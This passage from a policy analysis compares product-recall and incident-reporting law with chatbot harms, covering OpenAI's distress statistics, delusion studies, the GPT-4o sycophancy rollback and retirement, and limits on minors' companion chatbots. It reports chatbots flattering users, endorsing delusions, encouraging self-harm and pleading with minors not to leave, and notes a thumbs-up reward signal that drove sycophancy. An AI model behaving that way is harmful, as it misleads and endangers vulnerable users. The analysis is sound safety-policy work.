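- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The CPSC takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for up to 10 working days. It has to report even if the product has not yet hurt anyone, and the agency's staff advise, "when in doubt, report". In January 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly because it had been slow to report that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people and pets underneath.

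The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally may not disclose a company's report about a product unless the company agrees, the agency sues or settles over the product, or it publishes a finding about public health or safety. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but it also keeps outside researchers from studying the reports.

A company that learned its talking bear was telling children how to light matches might well have to report it, and so might the shops that sold it. The duty is much less likely to cover a chatbot on a website, which may not count as a consumer product. Congress could extend the duty to chatbots, but it would need to change what triggers a report. A kettle's wiring is either faulty or not, while every chatbot company knows that its model sometimes gives bad answers. If companies had to report each serious case in the example of 12 billion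 weekly conversations, the regulator would receive 12,000 reports a week, most of them about failures it already knew of. It would be more useful to require a report when a company found a new kind of serious failure, or when a known kind exceeded an agreed rate.

### AI incident databases and reporting rules

The public record of AI harm consists mostly of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known collections. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. It held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news articles. That monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

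The monitor's higher count does not mean it covers six times as much harm. Its software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a death in March and a lawsuit over it in September can become two incidents. It also includes articles about general trends.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to find the report, which must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases survived each step, one in 64 would reach the database. The losses are also uneven, so the databases are weakest on diffuse harm. A shocking reply to an American teenager may make world news the same day, while journalists may never hear about a credit-scoring model that disadvantages certain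 neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English.

Legal duties to report incidents would help, but few exist. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports to national authorities of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, and because the high-risk rules have been delayed, this duty will presumably have little effect until December 2027. Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classifies as posing a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

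The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health. American product law, by contrast, requires a company to report a dangerous defect before anyone is hurt. Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider generally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that no EU body is responsible for combining or publishing the reports. The Act and its code of practice also require some companies to monitor their products after release, but do not specify how to analyse the results.

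American state laws on frontier models cover only disasters and similarly grave events. California's SB 243 will produce yearly figures on referrals to crisis services, but a referral shows only that a safeguard operated, not whether the conversation did any harm.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

The most informative numbers so far come from OpenAI, which published them voluntarily. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two percentages came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap,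 so the figures can't be added together.

These figures measure distress among users but don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused, because any large group includes some people in crisis. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. Similarly, the number of suicidal people who call a telephone helpline doesn't measure the harm the helpline does. The OpenAI percentage could even rise for a good reason, if more people in trouble asked for help.

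To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how the chatbot replied, what the user did next, and what would have happened without the chatbot. On the first of these, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who judged replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

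Small detection errors can also distort the percentages. Suppose that one user in a thousand is planning suicide, and that software detects 99% of these users but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 999. The company would report a rate of about 0.2%, double the true rate, even though its software was right about 99.9% of users. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of false positives and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

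### What 185 accounts can show

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) started with people who believed they had come to harm. They analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account and coded what it described.

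Descriptions consistent with delusions appeared in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and others included religious missions and supposed scientific discoveries. More than half of all the accounts described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and 17% described a lost job. Four accounts reported a death by suicide.

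The study cannot show how common such harm is, because its sample consists of people who looked for a place to report it, and satisfied chatbot users had no reason to fill in the form. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of the accounts, but this may only reflect how many people use it. The accounts also cannot establish that chatbots caused the delusions. People who are becoming psychotic may talk to chatbots more, and 55% of those who wrote about themselves already had a psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers could not verify the stories, and pairs of raters agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of cases before a third rater settled disagreements. Morrin and colleagues say that they offer early signals and do not estimate prevalence or cause.

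Such signals are still useful, as the three toddlers with laundry packets were. Most of the accounts that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT had gained the ability to remember earlier chats. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but the dates could also reflect growing chatbot use and a form that opened in August, which would attract people with recent experiences. OpenAI could check whether troubling conversations became more common per user after the update, but the support group can't, because it doesn't know how many people were using ChatGPT without trouble.

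### Harm, exposure and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for working with such imperfect data. They start from the problem that a rising number of incidents can have three different causes, which a simple formula makes clear:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use of a chatbot doubles while its harm rate halves, so the total amount of harm stays the same. If journalists also become more interested and the share of cases they report triples, the database will show three times as many incidents. A legislator who looked only at the database would conclude that the product had become more dangerous, even though each use was half as likely to cause harm.

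The method begins with a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" An analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic, or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst should decline to answer. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in exposure and harm to place the problem in one of four categories.

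| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect those still at risk |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue present measures |

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on chatbots and self-harm. For 2024 and 2025, they asked how many conversations involved an American seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database was not much help. It contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase came from two entries that each covered many conversations. One of them was about a statement by OpenAI, so a company's decision to publish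 a statistic had made the recorded harm grow several thousandfold.

They therefore built an estimate from other sources. They used figures on ChatGPT's users and on web traffic to calculate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. They also estimated from OpenAI's tests that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

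| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled and the share of harmful replies fell by almost half. This result is classified as "Mitigating", even though the total number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues then allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. With those errors included, the probability of "Mitigating" was 59% and that of "Escalating" was 10%, with a 32% probability that the trends were too close to flat to classify.

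The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high, because the shares of undesirable replies came from tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. OpenAI warned that the error rates did not represent normal use. The direction of the trend is more believable, because OpenAI also estimated that its latest changes cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real conversations. But the method uses a single measurement of 0.15% for all 24 months, so it would miss any change in how often users raised the subject. It also doesn't distinguish between teenagers on companion services and adults on ChatGPT.

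Comparing whole years also hides shorter-term changes. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave harmful replies in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. In between, the number must have climbed steeply as more people used chatbots, then dropped when the models improved. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator deciding in January 2026 whether to act would have learned more from monthly figures.

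### How many people a study would need

A harmful reply does not necessarily injure anyone, and the most serious question is whether chatbots cause additional deaths. This is hard to determine because the same kinds of deaths happen without chatbots. Americans die by suicide at a rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, and a suicide caused by a chatbot would look much like the others. Laundry packet poisonings were easier to detect because no child had been poisoned by a packet before shops sold them, so even a few cases stood out.

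Suppose a product raises that rate by 10%, to 15.4 per 100,000. Researchers plan to compare two otherwise similar groups, one that uses the product and one that does not. They want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two yearly death rates per person, each group needs about

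*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.00014 and 0.000154, the answer is about 12 million person-years in each group.

With groups of that size, researchers would expect 1,680 deaths among non-users and 1,848 among users. Chance typically shifts that difference of 168 by about 59 in either direction. In a study a tenth as large, the expected difference would be about 17 deaths and the typical chance variation about 19, so the study would usually miss the effect.

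A 10% rise in the suicide rate among 100 million users would mean 1,400 more deaths a year. National statistics might not reveal it, because larger increases can happen for other reasons. American suicides rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

A study could easily find 12 million chatbot users but would struggle to find as many comparable non-users. People who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, income and much else, and heavy users may be lonelier to begin with. These differences could easily produce a 10% gap between the groups, and a larger study would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The comparison also gets harder as chatbots spread because fewer non-users remain, a problem Rose described using a society in which everyone smokes.

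Knowing which users are vulnerable would make rare harms much easier to detect. Suppose a product doubles the risk for 1% of users and does nothing to the rest. The rate across all users would rise by only 1%, and a study would need about 1.1 billion person-years in each group to detect it. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 1% and study only them, they would need about 170,000. Small reports like the one by Morrin and colleagues can suggest which users to study, though they can't measure the risk.

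### What company logs could add

Chatbot companies hold much of the missing information in their conversation logs. They know how many people use each version, how long those people talk to it and often what they talk about. A bleach manufacturer has no comparable record of how people use its product at home.

A company that checks its conversation logs could detect a faulty update quickly, before most hospitals had seen a single case of the resulting harm. Suppose its software checks ten million conversations a day and catches half of those that do serious harm. If one conversation in a million does serious harm, the software will find about five a day. If an update makes serious harm ten times as common, it will find about 50 the next day, far more than chance would explain.

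Companies could also create comparable groups of users, because they often give a new version to a random selection before releasing it to everyone. Since chance decides who gets it, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the new version. If a service with 1.2 billion weekly users divided them in half, each half would accumulate 12 million person-years in just over a week. But dependence may take months to develop, and a log normally ends when the user stops typing. The company doesn't know whether someone who stopped using the service is well, has switched to another chatbot or has died. To measure deaths, somebody would have to link the logs to health or death records.

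Detection software would need to look at whole conversations. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that content filters catch openly harmful messages but tend to miss a gradual process in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one tended to increase paranoia in the other. Simulated users are a poor substitute for patients, but the result suggests comparing the first hour of a conversation with the tenth, which would show the change even though each message might pass a filter.

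A company that measures its own product's harm has an interest in the result and also decides what to count. OpenAI has said that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones because its definitions will change. A regulator could require companies that change their definitions to apply both the old and new ones to the same sample of conversations, so that nobody mistakes a change in definition for a reduction in harm. Independent auditors could also test the software on conversations that clinicians have already labelled.

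### Privacy protection for logs

People tell chatbots about affairs, debts and illnesses, so any scheme that gives officials access to logs needs strong privacy protections. Regulators can expect disputes like the one over NEISS-R. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that hospitals will send records to a contractor, KONZA Health, which will pass on only what the CPSC needs, without information that identifies patients. KONZA will keep contact details in a separate file for up to six months, in case the agency wants to investigate a particular injury.

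Critics object that the contractor will still receive far more than it needs. Richard Trumka, a former CPSC commissioner, told the outlet that most cases do not require names or addresses and that holding them invites a data breach. The agency's manual supports this point, since it says investigators follow up fewer than 1% of cases. The American Hospital Association asked the CPSC to collect only the data needed to track injuries. A presentation for hospitals had described participation as required, but the agency's acting chairman later said it would remain voluntary.

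A scheme for chatbots could avoid part of this problem, because the company already holds the conversations and could do the filtering itself. The company would send the regulator counts by topic, age group and model version, leaving out any group small enough to identify someone. Approved researchers could read a limited sample of conversations on secure computers, with names and other identifying details removed. If they wanted to interview a user, the company could ask the user for permission and pass on contact details only if the user agreed. Linking logs to death records would need stricter rules, perhaps with an independent body matching the two and releasing only totals.

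Removing names protects a conversation less well than it protects a hospital record. A NEISS entry consists mostly of codes and a short description, while a long chat may mention the user's school, employer and recent divorce, which together could identify one person. Companies should therefore keep counts for years but delete most of the text after a fixed period, even though this would limit later research.

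The law would also have to restrict what else officials could do with the data. The CPSC can share NEISS-R information with other agencies, subject to legal limits. If police or immigration officers could obtain chat logs collected for safety research, some users would stop mentioning drugs, abuse or suicidal thoughts. They might lose a source of help, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the resulting drop in dangerous conversations meant that fewer people were in danger.

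## Recalls, rollbacks and withdrawal

A regulator that finds a dangerous product has to deal with the units people already own. For household goods, it usually arranges a recall. No comparable procedure exists for chatbots, but AI companies have reversed updates, retired models and barred minors on their own initiative, sometimes within days.

### From report to remedy

An American product recall usually begins when a company files a legally required defect report. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission then assess how badly the product could hurt someone, how likely that is, and how many units people have. A report is not an admission that a recall is necessary, and fewer than half of reported cases lead to a recall. If staff make a preliminary determination that the product poses a substantial hazard, they negotiate a corrective action plan with the company. Judge's *Falling off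 the Fast Track* calls this process the standard track.

Companies can avoid the determination by choosing a faster route. According to CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*, a company on the Fast Track must be ready to start its recall within 20 working days, and staff ordinarily make no finding about whether the product is defective. Avoiding an official finding is very valuable to a company that expects lawsuits, but the company must also stop selling the product immediately.

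CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* lists what the plan must contain. The company offers a full refund, or a repair or replacement that it has fully tested. It issues a joint news release with the agency, puts up posters in shops, writes to its distributors and retailers, and posts a notice on its website. It then files monthly progress reports until the CPSC closes the case. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their monthly reports.

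If a company refuses to cooperate, the CPSC can order it to warn the public and provide a remedy, but only after proving its case at a formal hearing, which can take years. In July 2021 the CPSC brought a case against Amazon over dangerous goods that other sellers had shipped through Amazon's warehouses, including carbon monoxide alarms that did not sound. Amazon did not contest that the goods were hazardous, but it denied that it was legally their distributor and disputed what remedies the agency could order. The agency issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued to overturn it.

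Publicity works faster. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Why the CPSC can’t do enough to protect consumers from dangerous products* recounts that in April 2021 the agency took the unusual step of publishing an urgent warning about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton objected at first but agreed to a recall less than three weeks later. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, says the vast majority of the CPSC's recalls are voluntary, though companies can face considerable pressure to agree to them.

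### How few consumers respond

On 27 August 2026 the CPSC announced a recall of about 20,134 sets of baby toys, which were listed on Amazon for about $27. One of the five toys in each set was a teether with silicone strings that could lodge in a child's throat. CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) mentions four choking incidents, none of which needed medical attention. To get a refund of $5.40, a fifth of the price of the set, a parent has to cut off all the strings, write "DESTROYED" on the toy in permanent marker, email a photograph of it to the company and throw away what is left.

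Parents are asked to destroy the teether for a good reason, since otherwise some would sell it or give it away. But a busy parent can remove the danger by throwing it in the bin, and many will probably decide that taking the photograph isn't worth the $5.40 refund. This recall is not unusually demanding. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Too much to recall* found that more than half of the recalls that offered refunds in one year put consumers through unnecessary and time-consuming steps.

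*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (CPSC, 2018) gives some figures on how many people respond to recalls. CPSC staff analysed about 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and calculated the correction rate, the share of units the company was known to have refunded, replaced or repaired.

| Units counted | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All units, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Units in consumers' hands | 6% |
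| Consumers' units priced under $20 | 4% |
| Consumers' units priced at $10,000 or more | 32% |
| Consumers' units, when the company contacted buyers directly | 50% |

Recalls therefore work well for products still on shelves but poorly for those already in homes. Direct contact seems to help enormously, though some of the difference may come from the products. Two of the cases with very high response rates involved emergency transmitters that might fail to call for help, which gave their owners a strong reason to act. If the same rates applied to the toy sets, a press release would correct about 1,200 of them and direct messages about 10,000. Amazon presumably has an email address for every buyer, so it could contact them directly.

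The correction rate makes recalls look worse than they are, because it counts a toy that its owner has thrown away as a failure. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the CPSC's workshop, argued that the agency should compare the hazards it had removed with the number of products still in use. Nancy Cowles, of the consumer group Kids In Danger, suspected that the reported rates were too high, because cases with a poor response tend to stay open and drop out of the data.

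Her organisation, Kids In Danger, later did its own count. For its *Recall Reality Report* (2024), it requested the CPSC's records on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022, but only 34 contained enough data. WSB-TV reported that owners or companies had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the items. The group concluded that the other 78% were still in homes or childcare facilities, which doesn't follow, because some parents will have thrown theirs away. Some of the items certainly remained in use, though. In three of the CPSC's 865 cases, somebody died after the recall was announced.

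### Repairs sent by software

Carmakers can often correct software faults over the air, without relying on owners to take their cars to a garage. *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026), from the trade site AutoSoftToday, counted 39 American software recalls in that quarter. Fifteen of them allowed a remote fix, and these covered 82% of the vehicles affected.

A software repair can reach nearly every car and still not work. Five of the 39 recalls were repeats, issued to correct an earlier repair. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* describes a Volvo recall of 413,151 vehicles with faulty rear-view cameras. Volvo had repaired more than 92% of them when it switched to a different remedy, which reset the count of repaired vehicles to zero.

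Tesla's recall of Autopilot is a closer comparison to chatbots, because the danger came from how people used the product. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs a driver who is paying attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated roughly 1,000 crashes and concluded that the system's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them new software.

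Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency objected that owners had to opt in to the change and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the recall. A regulator that recalled a chatbot would have the same problem. It could confirm within hours that a company had installed an update, but would have to test the chatbot again to learn whether the update had made people safer.

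### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented AI counterpart of a recall took place in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. Users were complaining that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says it even supported delusions.

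By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. In one stage, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

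OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they shared this weakness. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and people generally like flattery. The automated test results were also good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics were good.

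Recalls of household goods rarely work as well as OpenAI's rollback. OpenAI removed the faulty version five days after it began releasing it, without asking users to send in a photograph, as some product recalls do. A toy company using the Fast Track recall process has 20 working days to begin a recall, which may then reach only 6% of its customers.

Even so, the fast rollback did not prevent all the harm. If each of the 500 million users had ten conversations a week, they had about 3.6 billion conversations in those five days. If the update caused serious harm in just one extra conversation per million, about 3,600 people were hurt before the rollback was complete. Restoring the old model also did not help any user who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment because the new one encouraged it. OpenAI explained the fault in posts on its website, but a recall law could require a message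 to every account that had used the faulty version, telling people to reconsider what the chatbot had told them. Such messages would be cheap to send.

The version that OpenAI restored was also safer only in comparison with the one it withdrew. In late August 2025, the company said that one way GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o was by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OpenAI only had to decide that the earlier version was better, but a regulator would need to ask whether it was good enough.

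One advantage of going back to an old version is that the company already knows how it behaves, whereas a new fix may introduce a fault of its own. By January 2026 OpenAI was working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Rose's argument about preventive measures would predict these side effects, and a company ordered to correct a chatbot quickly would be particularly likely to cause them.

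### Retiring a model people rely on

OpenAI took two attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and withdrew the older model from most users. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

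*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some overlap. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A creative professional said that losing GPT-4o without notice had badly damaged a business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post, so the study shows the kinds of loss people felt but not how common they were. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar grief from Japanese users.

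It is hard to know how much weight regulators should give such protests. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and argues that a technically newer model may not effectively replace the old one for the people who used it. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Both could be true. Regulators should not treat attachment to a product as proof that it is safe, but treating it as proof of danger would make every well-liked product suspect.

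OpenAI did not call the retirement a recall or say that GPT-4o was defective. People can keep using a discontinued kettle for years, but when a company discontinues a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its own servers, everybody loses it on the same day. For users, this is much like a recall, but without an official explanation of any hazard. In its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the #keep4o movement complained that OpenAI had failed to give "plenty of notice", and two weeks' notice does seem short for a commercial decision. A law could reasonably require several months' notice when a company retires a model for business reasons and none when the model is dangerous.

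Businesses need that distinction too, because they may have built products or procedures around a model's habits. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations some older models for a limited transition period. OpenAI also kept an older version of GPT-4o available to software developers, although Wu notes that it withdrew the most recent version on 17 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that individual users were trying to recreate the model. These arrangements help when a model is retired for commercial reasons, but in a safety recall they would be a serious gap, as if a company had pulled a dangerous heater from the shops but kept supplying the heating element to other manufacturers.

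### Taking companions away from teenagers

Character.AI withdrew its chatbots from minors more gradually. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which faced several lawsuits, announced on 29 October that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives the same date for the end of open-ended chat.

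The reason for going slowly was that some of these teenagers were attached to their chatbots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to issue a public announcement. The article cites the 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024. He had become despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later interpreted this as a mix of withdrawal and grief. Nobody can tell from one case how much losing the chatbot contributed to his death, but the concern is reasonable.

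Nothing like this happens when a company recalls a toaster. Medicine is a better guide. Doctors reduce the dose of some sedatives over weeks because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. But withdrawing a chatbot gradually leaves teenagers exposed to the hazard for longer. A regulator could deal with this by treating the chatbot's functions separately. The company could switch off sexual role play and encouragement of self-harm on the first day, wind down ordinary conversation over a month, and meanwhile tell parents what was about to happen.

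### Are bans on companion chatbots recalls?

In the Brookings policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that laws restricting minors' access to companion chatbots are effectively recalls. Makers of medicines and medical devices must show that their products are safe before selling them, but software is exempt unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would base the requirement on a product's effect on health rather than its intended purpose. Companies would have to show before launch that a companion chatbot has working guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

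Because many companion chatbots are already on sale, Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. An unsafe chatbot would come off the market and return once its maker had redesigned it and shown that it was safe. Allowing it to return is meant to answer the complaint that bans are paternalistic and permanent. Bernstein points out that more than a third of new drug applications first receive a letter from the Food and Drug Administration listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually get approval.

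The brief also points out that a company may lose users if it makes its chatbot less flattering and its rivals don't, so even a well-meaning company has reason to wait for a rule that binds them too. A regulator with the power to compel a recall would rarely have to use it, because companies would act first to avoid the order. No American agency clearly has that power over companion chatbots now. Bernstein suggests giving it to the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

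The comparison is weaker on defects. A recall normally concerns a particular product with a particular fault. Under the Fast Track, the agency doesn't have to prove the fault, but only because the company has agreed to act. A law that takes every companion chatbot away from minors requires no finding about any one of them, and would count as a ban under American product law. Inclined baby sleepers illustrate the difference. In 2019 Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of its Rock 'n Play sleepers after more than 30 infants had died in them. In 2022 Congress banned all inclined sleepers for infants, whoever made them. The ban rested on a judgement that the whole design was dangerous, and Bernstein needs to defend the same kind of judgement.

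The evidence is strong enough for some of the harms. A company can't seriously argue that a chatbot should engage a 13-year-old in sexual role play. The evidence that companions displace friendships is much weaker, since lonely teenagers may simply use them more. Rose's greater willingness to remove new exposures supports Bernstein here, because companion chatbots for children are recent and nobody has shown that children need them. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) objects that a ban would cut young people off from support at any hour, and cites a survey in which 72% of respondents had tried an AI companion. That figure shows that companions are popular but doesn't show whether they help.

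A recall needs a remedy, but a refund is enough, so regulators could recall a companion chatbot that nobody knew how to fix. The problem is Bernstein's claim that the product can come back. A company can repair a broken filter and demonstrate the result, but simulated companionship is harder to repair because it is what customers came for. Under the GUARD Act, a company could return to the market by making something other than a companion, but the Act seems to provide no procedure for showing that its companion is safe. To turn the ban into a recall, Congress would have to add one and specify what evidence would count. For effects on social development, that would probably mean following a limited group of teenagers for several years.

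In a contested recall, the CPSC has to prove that the product is hazardous, so calling a measure a "recall" doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company. Approval before sale, the other half of Bernstein's proposal, does put the burden on companies. Legislators may well want to adopt that rule for children's companions, but ordinary recall law doesn't contain it, so they should argue for it openly and acknowledge its drawbacks.

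Deciding what to recall would also be difficult. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that, for policy purposes, there is no meaningful line between AI companions and general chatbots that people use for companionship. A recall limited to apps sold as companions would therefore miss ChatGPT, while recalling ChatGPT for all minors would also take away their homework help.

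Bernstein offers a way around this, probably the most useful idea in the brief. Since chatbots are software, a company could disable a harmful feature remotely, as carmakers do with over-the-air recalls. For example, a regulator might order companies to stop their chatbots from pleading with minors who try to leave, whatever the product was called. As in an ordinary recall, there would be an identified fault and an available fix. The regulator could check the fix by running a thousand test conversations in which the user says goodbye. Disabling one feature would also leave attached users with most of what they had before, although Bernstein notes that even adults have been greatly distressed when companies changed a companion's personality.

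### Copies that nobody can withdraw

All of this depends on the company controlling the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, on what would have happened if the sycophantic GPT-4o had been open: "you can't roll these things back".

The developer could publish a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old one, but it usually has no list of who has copies and no way to alter them. Other programmers may also have modified the model and released it under new names. Recalled toys break and bottles of bleach run out, so fewer stay in use even if nobody responds to the recall, but a model file doesn't wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. Most people will move on to better models in time, though those who keep an old one may be the most attached to it,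 like the users who tried to rebuild GPT-4o.

The problem is smaller than it looks for ordinary consumers, because many people use open-weight models only through an app whose maker runs the model on a server. The app maker can replace the model for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did, so a regulator could direct its orders at the app maker. If that company is abroad, Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove the app from their American stores, which would greatly reduce its reach but would not stop people from using a website.

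Only the precautions a developer takes before release are effective for the copies that remain. It would make sense to ask for more testing of an open-weight model than of a hosted one with the same abilities, since a mistake in the hosted one might last only five days. How much more should depend on how many people are likely to use the open-weight model without a company in between, which at present is probably a small share of consumers.

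The share could grow if manufacturers start putting open-weight models directly into products. OpenAI was able to suspend FoloToy's access within a day because the teddy bear relied on OpenAI's servers. If a model ran on a chip inside the bear, with no internet connection, neither the developer nor the toy company could switch it off. The CPSC would have to recall the bear, and parents would have to send it back.

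## Liability after harm

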